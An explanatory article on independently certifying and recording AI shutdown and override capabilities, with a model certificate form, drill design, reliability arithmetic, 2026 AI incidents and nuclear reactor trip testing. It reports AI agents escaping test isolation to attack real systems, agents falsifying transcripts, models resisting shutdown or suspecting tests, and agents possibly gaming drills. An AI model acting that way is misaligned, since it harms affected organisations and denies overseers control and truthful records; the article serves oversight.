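# Independent certification and sealed, dated records of AI shutdown and override capabilities

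## Why the proof has to exist before the incident

An outside body certifies AI shutdown and override by testing whether the people who run an AI system can stop or overrule it, and recording the result before anything has gone wrong. The record is dated and sealed so that someone other than the operator could detect a later change. Nuclear power, aviation and automated trading have long kept records of roughly this kind. For AI systems, the practice still exists mostly in bills, proposals and papers.

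Suppose an AI agent (a program in which a language model takes actions by itself, such as running code or sending payments) wipes a company's customer records on a Tuesday night. By Wednesday the customers, the insurer and probably a regulator want to know whether the operator could have stopped it with the software, staff and permissions in place that night. The answer determines whether the next argument is about why nobody stopped the agent or why the operator was running something it had no means of stopping.

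Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, tried to count how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different laboratories coded some 1,400 incidents and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that Perez retained. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, either legal authority or technical capacity was missing. For AI agents, it was mostly technical capacity. The figures deserve some caution because it is hard to tell afterwards whether a stop was possible, and the language models judged this from accounts of incidents already over.

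Human investigators who arrive late have the same trouble. After an incident, competent engineers revoke passwords, rebuild machines, patch the software and repair the off switch if it failed. A test the following week measures the repaired system. Because logs are bulky, operators commonly overwrite old entries on a schedule set without considering future lawsuits.

The operator also holds whatever records survive and has a stake in what they show. It can influence what outsiders report without forging anything, by deciding which weeks they may examine or what they may publish. One example, from a review unrelated to any incident, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a research organization that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted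 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers. METR had secured the right to disclose this. A few weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was produced under terms that let Anthropic veto publication outright, though Anthropic redacted nothing. Neither arrangement implies bad faith, and competitors would read the evidence. But an investigator looking into a failed shutdown without the legal power to compel answers would face similar terms.

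### What a kill switch is

"Kill switch" is the popular name for the means of stopping an AI system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines it as something that lets an organization rapidly shut down the processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event in progress. Refineries and chemical plants have such systems to halt a process when conditions become hazardous.

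An AI system has no single obvious place for a shutdown control. Feldgoise and colleagues sort the possibilities into levels, which they offer only as a rough guide. At the hardware and physical infrastructure level, someone disconnects a chip or an entire data center. At the network level, someone blocks one internet address or cuts the connections among many. At the software level, a developer might revoke the access that a customer's programs have to the model, or block the surrounding program that gives the model its tools.

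Each level has what they call an intervention owner, meaning whoever has technical control of the switch there and can carry out an order to use it. The owner may not be the developer. A firm that rents its computing power can turn off its own software, but the company it rents from controls the power supply to the machines. Asking whether a firm can stop its agent therefore requires specifying the level and who would act. Feldgoise and colleagues list what a person ordering a stop has to find out: where the incident originates, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how anyone will verify that the stop worked. Nobody can know beforehand where an incident will originate, but a firm can prepare a list of owners with phone numbers and a method of checking that a stop has worked months earlier.

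Off switches also differ in how much they disable. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until July 1. Anthropic had a working off switch but lacked the finer control that the order required.

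Restriction is a finer control that leaves a system running with less, such as lower speed, fewer tools or fewer users. Stopping ends the activity or cuts off access. An override cancels or replaces something the system is doing without necessarily stopping it, as when a clerk reverses a payment that an agent has ordered and the agent moves on to the next invoice. A firm can be good at one of these and bad at another, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, covers both stopping and restricting. According to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, developers of AI systems would have to keep the capability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down".

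All of this assumes the system does not resist. Researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system built to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

There are several kinds of evidence about a switch, and people use the words for them loosely. A log is a record of events that the system or its operator makes as they happen. An attestation is a signed statement that something was in a given state at a given time, and the signer may be the operator itself. An audit is an examination of the system and its records to check claims about them. A certification is an independent body's statement that a system met stated criteria, with a scope and a period of validity. A certificate issued without an independent evaluation is only an attestation, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration treats such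 an evaluation as a prerequisite for certification in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024).

### Two companies that believed their tests were sealed

Two sets of incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 show what happens when people trust a safeguard without proof that it works. Both mainly concern containment, meaning the controls that keep a system inside a closed test environment, and only secondarily shutdown, but the problem of evidence is the same for each.

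In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security holes. It ran the tests in an environment it had built to keep the models off the internet, and it switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The isolation failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR staff wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and compromised parts of its production systems between July 11 and 13.

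Going by OpenAI's own technical report of August 26, whether it could have stopped them depends on the date. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier run of the same evaluation. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required, though as far as an outsider can tell, they could have stopped it. OpenAI took a compromised component offline on July 5, added restrictions, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. During the attack itself, OpenAI had not yet noticed anything to stop. It detected suspicious activity on July 19 and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had gone public about the intrusion.

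It is hard to say how long the stop then took. OpenAI halted the active runs of the evaluation soon after it looked into the alert. It says that by July 23 staff had reported all work with that family of models shut down, that on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible, and that on July 29 it shut down one more saved version, which had little traffic and which it had only later identified. The same document could therefore support three, five or nine days as the time OpenAI needs to stop a model. The dates are harder to interpret because OpenAI may not have been trying to shut down the whole family on the first day, and they can't be judged without a definition of "stopped" from before the event.

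METR could not settle the point. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, a period that ended a week before the shutdown began. Within those dates, a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data, and the timestamps were reconstructions. Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained passages the agents had falsified, though all on a small scale. The investigators also noticed that a large fraction of the agents in two batches cut off at the same point early on July 12, and they do not know why. Few investigators of a corporate failure will get better conditions than METR had, with six days on the premises, over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and a host that invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out.

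OpenAI's first public disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model reached the open internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems, a different organization each time. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the environment knew. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first signs, which is decent evidence of a shutdown capability. However, the earliest incident dated from April, and a shutdown capability is of little use while the operator doesn't know there is a problem.

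In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It had since widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It also withdrew its July explanation that the models attacked real targets because they took them for part of a simulation. It now judged that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. To its credit, Anthropic found and published all of this itself, but for about six weeks the July version was the available evidence, and anyone making a decision in August would have relied on it.

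The companies' own accounts suggest that the record of these safeguards beforehand consisted mostly of intentions. OpenAI's description of its test environment sets out what it designed the controls to permit and prevent, but cites no dated test showing that they did so. Anthropic's July account mentions the sentence in the prompt and a misunderstanding with its partner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, and that it had needed other layers, including a process for verifying that the environment was sealed. It now advises evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

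METR has called for independent inquiries into such incidents to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active at the time. It acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Much of that inquiry can only happen after the incident, but the active safeguards can be recorded beforehand. A dated entry from the day before, backed by a test, would save investigators a good part of that work.

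### A firm with a certificate

A record made before an incident can become outdated because the system keeps changing after it is certified. NTIA relays a commenter's warning that audits before deployment may not fully capture how a system behaves once it is in use. OpenAI drew a similar lesson about its own controls after July, writing that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once."

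On March 1 an independent body certifies that a firm can stop every running copy of its AI agent within five minutes. The certifier has watched the test, and the claim is true that day. On April 10 the firm needs more computing capacity and starts running the agent in another group of its cloud provider's data centers. Nobody connects the new data centers to the shutdown switch. On April 20 a copy of the agent does damage.

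By then the certificate is fifty days old and has been wrong for ten days. The switch would still halt every copy in the regions that the certifier tested, but the copies in the new region would keep running. Perez says one way AI agents differ from older machinery is that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The saved version that OpenAI found on July 29 is a similar but milder real case.

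Without the certificate, the firm discovers the gap on April 21, connects the new region in an afternoon, and invites an investigator to a demonstration in which everything stops within five minutes. The demonstration is honest, but the investigator can't use it to establish whether the firm could have shut everything down on April 20.

With the certificate, the investigator has a baseline dated March 1 and can ask what changed after it. Answering that requires a record of the new region made on April 10, in a form the firm could not alter on April 21. The investigator must also find out where the agent that did the damage was running. If it was in one of the old regions, the switch would have worked on it, and the new region's lack of connection to the switch had nothing to do with the harm.

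## What a shutdown certificate must state, and how the claim is tested

The certifier in that example wrote on March 1 that the firm could stop every running copy of its agent within five minutes. Nobody can test that claim as written, because the certifier and the firm could disagree in good faith about what counts as a copy, whether a paused agent has stopped, and when the five minutes begin. They would probably discover the disagreement after April 20, when each interpretation would favor someone's interests.

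Perez asks five questions about any means of stopping a system: what it can stop, at what site, who can use it, how quickly it works, and what other harm it might do. These questions supply about half of the form below, and the rest covers what the incidents of 2026 left unclear. The form is a sketch and has no legal force. Most operators would need to do some work before they could fill it in, judging by a review of thirty deployed agent systems that Perez cites. Most of the developers in the review had disclosed no internal safety testing and almost nothing about how to oversee or stop their systems.

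### The fields

The form starts with the system and its version. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from several countries, uses "AI model" for the program that turns inputs into outputs and "AI system" for the model together with components such as content filters and user interfaces. A shutdown certificate has to name the whole system. As Perez explains, when someone asks a model to send an email, the model only produces a request, which an ordinary program with access to the email account carries out. People can stop the email by revoking that program's password, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model produces. Two firms that use the same model can therefore differ in what they can stop. A firm can also lose its shutdown capability by editing the surrounding program, even if the model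 stays the same.

The instances are the separate running copies. The entry should give their number and location on the day of the test and state whether the count includes copies engineers use for trials, idle copies that wake on a timer, and helper agents that the main agent starts on its own.

Each available action needs its own line in the certificate and its own test. CyberScoop reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill, covers throttling, suspension and shutdown. The certificate should list these along with overrides, such as cancelling a single payment. Every line should also include Perez's condition that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. A message telling the agent to stop does not meet this condition, because the agent can ignore it.

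The entry has to list the people who can order the action and how they prove who they are. If only one executive has the authority, she may be unreachable when the order is needed, but if the authority is too loose, someone could use the shutdown to cause harm. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

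The time to effect needs a defined start and end, which OpenAI's shutdown in July lacked. It makes sense to measure from when an authorized person gives the order to the last action any copy of the AI takes on the outside world, and to time separately how long the firm took to notice the trouble.

A well-defined time limit can still be the wrong one. Song and colleagues separate verification (did I build the system right?) from validation (did I build the right system?). A certifier can verify that a firm meets its five-minute limit. Whether that limit is short enough depends on how much the agent can do in five minutes, which a careful certifier would state beside the limit.

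Conditions are the circumstances in which the claim holds, such as ordinary load, a reachable engineer and a working login service, and they include the kind of incident. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a malicious customer with an agent that has left its closed environment without the company knowing. The company might block the customer by internet address or withdraw their access, but stopping the agent may take a combination of broader switches and more coordination. A successful test against the customer is therefore weak evidence that the company could stop the agent.

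The exclusions matter because people who hear that a firm can stop its AI system will assume there are none. The largest exclusion concerns model weights, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as the billions of numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy. A company that serves a model over the internet from its own servers can cut off every user, but once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot shut down the copies other people run. A licensed copy on a customer's own machines is a less serious case, because a switch may exist but the customer controls it.

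The last items on the form are the expiry date and the changes that void the certificate. For an example of a completed form, suppose the firm's agent pays suppliers' invoices and runs in two of its cloud provider's regions (groups of data centers), East and West.

| Field | The firm's entry on March 1 |
|---|---|
| System and version | Invoice agent, release 4.2: the model, the program around it, its six tools and its permissions on that day |
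| Instances covered | Every copy the firm runs, including helper agents; 340 copies on the test day, all in East and West |
| Actions available | Hold new payments; withdraw access to the bank and to email; stop all copies; cancel one payment before the bank accepts it |
| Who may order them | The duty manager or the head of payments, each alone; the on-call engineer calls back on a known number, then acts |
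| Time to effect | Five minutes from the order to the last outside action by any copy; 3 minutes 40 seconds in the test |
| Conditions | Ordinary load, day or night; a working login service; one engineer on call; no copy on machines outside the firm's control |
| Exclusions | Payments the bank has already accepted; copies that two customers run themselves; the model's published weights |
| Expiry | August 31, provided that the firm passes a drill every month |
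| Changes that void it | A new region or cloud provider, a new model, a new tool, wider permissions, a change to the login service or the on-call rota |

If 340 copies each send one payment a minute, they can send 1,700 payments in the five minutes the firm allows itself for a shutdown. A customer might reasonably ask for a spending cap as well as a shutdown switch.

The outcome in April depends on the wording of the instances entry. If the firm had written "all copies in East and West", the certificate would still have been true on April 20, but it would not have helped a supplier whose money left from the new region. A firm's lawyers might well prefer that version. Because the entry says "every copy the firm runs", the claim became false on April 10, and under the last row the certificate lapsed that day, whether or not anybody noticed. The investigator can then ask why the firm was running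 a payment agent without a valid certificate, which is much easier to answer than whether a repaired switch would have worked ten days earlier.

### From a meeting room to a live stop

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imagined incident without touching the system. It takes an afternoon. The firm might learn that the duty manager has no number for the cloud provider, or that two people each believed the other would give the order. Staff can also rehearse scenarios that would be too dangerous to stage. They can practice the sort of judgment OpenAI's on-call staff made in June, when they advised that stopping a run was not required. But the exercise does not show whether the shutdown command works.

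A staging copy is a duplicate of the system, with fake money and no customers, that engineers use to try out changes. They can stop it twenty times a day and under harsh conditions, such as breaking the login service halfway through or replacing the agent with a program written to evade the switch. But a staging copy has fewer instances and simpler permissions than the real system, and nobody adds a region to it in a hurry because the business needs capacity. The firm's engineers could have stopped their staging copy every day in April without finding the gap.

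A partial live test stops part of the real system, perhaps one region at four in the morning or one action such as access to email. Because it uses the real passwords and configuration, it reveals faults that a test on a staging copy would miss. It does not show what happens when 340 copies all lose access in the same minute.

Only a full live drill, in which the firm stops everything and measures the result, tests the claim as worded in the certificate. Even then, the drill shows only what happened on one day, under one load and with one set of people, and presumably with an agent that wasn't misbehaving.

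These tests measure different things depending on whether the staff know about them in advance. Perez recounts an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and no one pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. An inspector who pressed that button the day before would have had no reason to fail it. An announced drill, with the engineer at her desk and the procedure open on the screen, measures the mechanism under the best conditions. An unannounced drill also measures how long it takes to reach someone and convince them that the emergency is real. That delay may well be longer for staff who watch for something that hardly ever happens, since their attention fades.

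A firm should probably begin with announced drills, because surprising people with an untested switch is reckless, and move to unannounced ones once the mechanism works reliably. Someone senior and the certifier must know about an unannounced drill in advance so that they can call it off. Ideally, the agent should not know. An agent that reads staff email and calendars could learn the date of a drill, and people have built machines to cheat on tests before, as Volkswagen did when it programmed its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. The certificate should record who knew about each drill beforehand.

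### Checking what continues

If the duty manager orders a stop at 10:00 and the firm's control panel shows no running copies at 10:04, the certifier still has a fair amount to check.

The agent may have placed sixty payments in a queue that another program sends to the bank every 15 minutes. The certifier can test for this by queuing a few one-cent payments to an account she controls just before the drill and checking whether any arrive after 10:04. Freezing the queue could be wrong, since some of the payments may be wages, so the firm should decide beforehand whether to do it and write the decision down.

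Helper agents are harder to count because they may run under other names or with borrowed passwords. The certifier needs to count copies from sources that the switch does not use, such as the cloud provider's bill, the network traffic, or the bank's record of logins. If the firm stops every copy on its list and then checks the same list, any copy missing from the list keeps running and the check does not find it. Copies in the new region could have kept running this way through a full live drill on April 15, and the drill would still have received a perfect score.

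Many services issue temporary passes that work until they expire, perhaps for an hour, even after someone disables the account. The certifier should therefore keep one and try it once the account is disabled.

A system that has been shut down can start again. Software that manages large systems commonly restarts any program that stops unexpectedly, and a standby copy may take over when the main one stops responding. The certifier has to keep watching for longer than the longest restart or takeover delay, which may mean overnight. A stored backup does nothing until someone restores it, but restoring it can also bring back old permissions. A careful drill therefore includes restarting the system and checking again that the shutdown switch works.

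### The cost of stopping on purpose

Operators will object that live drills hurt people who depend on the service. The invoice firm's suppliers would wait for their money, and the harm would be greater at a hospital or a power company. Feldgoise and colleagues observe that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage. Perez points out that an abrupt stop in a process plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, which is why trained operators shut a plant down in sequence. A company's monthly drills could conceivably do more harm than its agent would have done.

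The objection holds for frequent full drills but is weaker against testing in general, because a firm can test the chain in overlapping parts. On Monday the duty manager gives the order without warning, and the engineer sends the real command to a dummy copy. On Wednesday the engineer sends the command through the login service to a few live copies in East. On Friday the firm withdraws access in West at a quiet hour and traces the effect through to the halted copies and the frozen queue. Each later test starts within the part of the chain that the previous one covered, so the connections between parts are tested too. Nuclear operators test reactor trip systems in overlapping parts for much the same reason.

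Partial tests will not reveal a problem that appears only when everything stops at once, such as a login service that collapses under 340 simultaneous requests. The firm also needs an occasional full drill, and it can limit the disruption by combining the drill with maintenance that would have taken the system down anyway. If the firm cannot tolerate losing the agent for ten planned minutes at night, with engineers standing by, an unplanned stop will do more damage.

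### What twelve clean drills are worth

Say the firm has passed twelve monthly drills. Let p be the chance that the switch fails on any one attempt. The chance of n clean drills in a row is then (1 − p)^n, if the drills are independent of one another. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, known as the 95 percent upper bound:

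p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Twelve clean drills put an upper bound of about 22 percent on the switch's failure rate. The actual rate may be lower, but if it were higher, the chance of twelve clean drills would be less than one in twenty. A single failure among the twelve raises the bound to about 34 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 clean drills, or 25 years of monthly ones.

By the same reasoning, twelve clean rounds of partial tests give the same 22 percent bound as twelve clean full drills, provided that the parts of the chain fail independently and the tests cover every connection between them. However, the part that the firm tests least sets the bound for the whole chain. If the firm has tried cutting the agent off at the cloud provider only once, the bound for any stop that depends on that step is 95 percent, which is practically no information.

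A different calculation applies to faults that sit unnoticed, such as an expired password on the emergency account. Let r be the number of such faults a year and T the test interval in years, and suppose that only a test reveals a fault. The chance that a fault arises within one interval is roughly rT. On average it arises halfway through and stays hidden for the other half. The share of time during which the switch is broken and nobody knows is therefore about

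rT / 2

If the switch develops a fault once every ten years on average (r = 0.1), it will be broken about 5 percent of the time with yearly tests and about 0.4 percent of the time with monthly tests. This is the best argument for frequent, modest drills over elaborate yearly ones.

Both formulas assume independent tests with a constant p, which fits AI systems badly. Twelve drills run by the same engineer with the same script, always on a quiet Tuesday morning, are closer to one repeated drill than to twelve independent ones. Halting 340 copies with a single command doesn't count as 340 tests, because if the command had failed, none of the copies would have halted. And if the firm releases new software every week, each monthly drill tests a system that is replaced within a week, so it isn't clear that there is a single p to estimate.

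The constant fault rate is doubtful for a related reason. If one weekly release in fifty breaks the switch, the firm gets about one hidden fault a year, ten times the rate above. Monthly tests then leave the switch broken about 4 percent of the time. For yearly tests the formula gives 50 percent, but the exact figure is about 37 percent, because the formula is only accurate when faults are rare between tests. These faults arrive with releases rather than evenly through the month, so a firm that tests the switch straight after every release will catch most of them within hours.

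Perez reports that some models have resisted shutdown in controlled experiments, and that models often suspect they are being tested. If a model cooperates in drills but would not in an incident, three hundred clean drills are no better evidence about the incident than twelve. The best available remedy is to certify only controls that work on the surrounding program, and to attack those controls on the staging copy with a hostile stand-in for the model, so that the result depends less on how the model behaves. The 22 percent figure is best read as the bound under drill conditions, with an unknown amount to add for whatever the drills did not reproduce. It still shows that a dozen tests cannot support a firm's claim of 99.9 percent reliability.

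### When the certificate runs out

The certificate needs an expiry date because some changes may go unnoticed. Six months is a guess, and the right period depends on how quickly such changes accumulate, so the monthly drills matter more than the date. If the firm skips or fails a drill, the certificate should lapse until the firm passes one.

The firm also needs a workable rule for changes that people do notice. If any change voided the certificate, a firm with weekly releases would need a new one every week and would soon stop reporting small changes. If the rule were too loose, a change could break the shutdown switch while the certificate remained valid. The rule should therefore sort changes by whether they could affect the switch. A new region, model or cloud provider, or a new tool that can spend money or start other agents, voids the certificate until the certifier has seen a new test.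 An ordinary release triggers an automatic test the same day, and the certifier receives the result. A change that can't affect the switch, such as a new color for the login page, only needs to be logged.

The weakness is that the firm does the sorting. The firm can reduce this weakness by choosing triggers that outsiders can see for themselves, such as a new region, which appears on the cloud provider's bill. Better still, it can set up its systems so that the agent will not start in any region the switch cannot reach, which would have prevented the April gap. Some changes are not the firm's decision, as when the cloud provider alters its login service or the only engineer who understood the procedure resigns.

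### June 12, 2026

The government order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 was also an unplanned test of most of these fields. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The government has not published the directive, so its wording comes from Anthropic, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

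There was some doubt about what counted as an order. An Anthropic source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that the government had telephoned at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The models stayed up, and Anthropic acted after the letter. If a certificate clearly stated who may order a stop, and in what form, an investigator would know whether to measure the response time from the call or the letter.

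The best evidence for when the stop took effect comes from Willison (2026), a software developer outside the company who had no stake in showing that the shutdown worked. He ran a script that asked Fable for a short reply about once a minute and recorded the results as they happened, then published the log. Fable answered just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, and at 9:59 the request failed with a message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. That is 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter, or about nine hours after the telephone call. It is unclear how much of that time was spent on engineering, because Axios reports that Anthropic's leaders were also talking to the administration after learning of the planned controls. The log also covers only one account and one means of access.

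Willison's log also suggests why a certifier should not assume that a stop is complete when the operator announces it. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's status notice, which is marked 12:50 a.m. on June 13 without a time zone. A post on DEV Community (2026) gives the time as Coordinated Universal Time, which would be 8:50 p.m. Eastern on June 12. If that is correct, Anthropic posted the notice 69 minutes before Willison lost access. The post is weak evidence, but Willison separately noted that he could still use Fable on Anthropic's website at 9:01 p.m.

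Anthropic could not complete the stop alone. Customers could also reach the models through Amazon's cloud service. In a notice at 9:26 p.m. Eastern, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Amazon said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Other companies had built Fable into their own products. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to look for it in internal tools, under alternative model names and in fallback settings. One such company, the workplace software maker Notion, told customers that custom agents set to Fable would use Opus 4.8, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026). Keeping the agents running on a different model was the right outcome for an order about a model, but it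 would have been a failed stop if the agents themselves had been doing harm.

Anthropic could not cut off only foreign users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios notes that Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, so it evidently had some finer controls, but sorting people by nationality is a different task from blocking a country. A filter based on location would admit a French engineer in Ohio and block an American in Paris. On the firm's form, Anthropic could have claimed "stop access for all customers" under actions available, with a measured time of a few hours, but would have had to leave "stop access by nationality" blank.

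The episode was a limited test of shutdown. No model was misbehaving, so nothing resisted the stop and nobody had to detect a problem first. Anthropic wrote about customers and users losing access, but did not mention whether copies inside the company kept running. Testing shutdown this way is also expensive, since by Anthropic's account the order recalled a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

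Bringing the models back took longer than removing them. Anthropic restored Mythos to a set of US organizations after the government approved this on June 26, and the controls were lifted on June 30. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1, with Anthropic's cloud partners to follow. Fable came back with an additional filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported way around its safeguards in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests. The July version was therefore different from the one Anthropic had withdrawn in June, and Anthropic would have had to test its switch again under a form like the firm's.

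## Nuclear power: repeated tests of reactor shutdown and the records they leave

Nuclear operators have for decades filled in forms similar to the invoice firm's. An emergency reactor shutdown, called a trip or scram, drops neutron-absorbing control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. In Westinghouse-designed reactors, electromagnetic grippers hold the rods up. Sensors measure quantities such as neutron flux and the water level in the steam generators. When enough readings pass a limit, logic circuits open two circuit breakers wired in series. If either breaker opens, the grippers lose their current and the rods fall. A power cut also releases the rods, which means that many faults shut the reactor down by themselves.

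### Testing a reactor while it runs

A US plant's license includes technical specifications, which set out what equipment has to work, how often staff must test it, and what they must do if it fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, publishes a model version for Westinghouse plants. Its 2021 edition includes these tests of the trip system:

| Part | Test | Default interval |
|---|---|---|
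| Sensor channels | Compare each reading with those of other channels | 12 hours |
| Neutron-flux channels | Inject a signal as near the sensor as practicable and check the response | 184 days |
| Logic circuits | Apply combinations of inputs and check the outputs | 92 days, one of the two circuits each time |
| Trip breakers | Operate the breaker's trip device | 62 days, one of the two breakers each time |
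| Manual trip | Operate it from the switch | 18 months |
| Response time | Measure from the sensor passing its limit to the grippers losing voltage | 18 months, channels in turn |

Staff test the breakers in turn, so each one goes about four months between tests. A bypass breaker carries the current while staff open the main one, so the reactor keeps running. Staff must test the bypass breaker before putting it in service. They may use it for at most four hours, and only while the other main breaker works.

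If a breaker fails its test, staff have 24 hours to repair it. If they can't, they have six more hours to bring the plant to hot standby, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still hot. The time limit normally starts when a senior licensed operator determines that the equipment doesn't meet its requirement, which leaves little room to dispute the start time later. For most faulty sensor channels, staff have 72 hours to switch the channel to its tripped state, where it counts as a vote for shutdown.

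Technicians also record both the state in which they found a channel and the state in which they left it. If the trip point has drifted too far, they must reset it, and they must check whether the channel works properly before returning it to service. An accident investigator would want the as-found value, since the as-left value describes the channel only after adjustment. An AI operator could easily make the same two entries for each drill, but an engineer who finds an expired password ten minutes before a drill will be tempted to renew it and record a pass.

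Federal quality assurance rules require plants to keep test records that show who took the data, what the result was, whether it was acceptable, and what staff did about any deficiency. Inspectors can later ask for these records and compare them with their own observations.

NRC staff based acceptable test intervals for the breakers on failure rates and a target for how much of the time the system could be unavailable, much like the earlier formula for hidden faults. The intervals in the table are defaults, and some operators now have more control over theirs. At Three Mile Island Unit 1, NRC allowed certain test frequencies to move from the license to a program that the operator controls, using a risk-based industry method.

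### Salem Unit 1, February 1983

The automatic shutdown on Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days, even though the plant had a test schedule, two breakers on each reactor, and a computer that printed the sequence of events after a trip. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) gave the NRC's commissioners the staff's account of how the failures happened.

An automatic signal could open each breaker only through its undervoltage attachment, a latch that releases when its coil loses voltage. A manual trip used both that attachment and a separate shunt attachment.

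Earlier failures on Unit 2 had been a warning. On August 20, 1982, a breaker failed a routine test. On January 6, 1983, one of the unit's two breakers stayed closed when the reactor needed to trip. The plant's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas (PSE&G), blamed dirt and corrosion in the undervoltage attachment. Workers then cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the attachments on Unit 1, supervised by a Westinghouse representative. On February 20 both Unit 1 breakers opened when they should have.

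On February 22, Unit 1 lost an electrical supply and, with it, control of the water feeding its steam generators. About 20 seconds later, the water level had fallen far enough to trigger an automatic trip signal, but neither breaker responded. The shift supervisor had just decided to trip the reactor by hand, and the operator did so after pulling the handle off the switch and putting it back on. The NRC describes the manual trip as almost simultaneous with the automatic signal, which made the failure easy to miss. The operators also cleared the alarm panel without noting the source of the trip signal. Workers then restarted the reactor without realizing anything had failed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

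On February 25 the water level fell again, and both breakers again failed to open on the automatic signal. The operators took 20 to 30 seconds to work out the state of the plant and then tripped the reactor by hand. They were reacting to the plant's condition and did not realize until about 30 minutes later that the protection system had failed. In interviews, they could not say whether a red light on the status panel meant that the system had signaled a trip or that the breakers had opened.

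The operators shut the reactor down manually in time. According to the analysis the staff reviewed, pressure would have stayed within design limits if the operators had shut off the turbine within about 90 seconds of losing feedwater, even with the reactor still running. A longer failure could rupture the reactor's cooling system, as NRC's *Issue 75 Generic Implications ATWS Events Salem Nuclear Plant* explains.

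An NRC team was at the plant on February 26, and its questions led PSE&G to look again at the printout from February 22, which had held evidence of the earlier failure for four days. PSE&G had reviewed the trip, but it had no formal review procedure, and the reviewers were unfamiliar with how to interpret the timing of the entries.

The staff concluded that the main cause was excessive wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and improper maintenance. PSE&G had not run a preventive maintenance program for the breakers since installing them, and said it had not known about two Westinghouse bulletins from 1974 that recommended one. The breakers were also not on the plant's master equipment list. The January work order wrongly classed the job as unrelated to safety, so the quality assurance department did not review it.

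Workers lubricated the devices after the second failure, which made the cause harder to establish, and nobody could reproduce the fault. Westinghouse examined one attachment and could not rule out friction, because the handling and lubrication would have hidden it. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests that an unapproved lubricant applied in January may have made the breakers stick, while the NRC staff emphasized a lack of lubrication. Because the parts had since been oiled, it would be difficult to tell which explanation is right by examining them.

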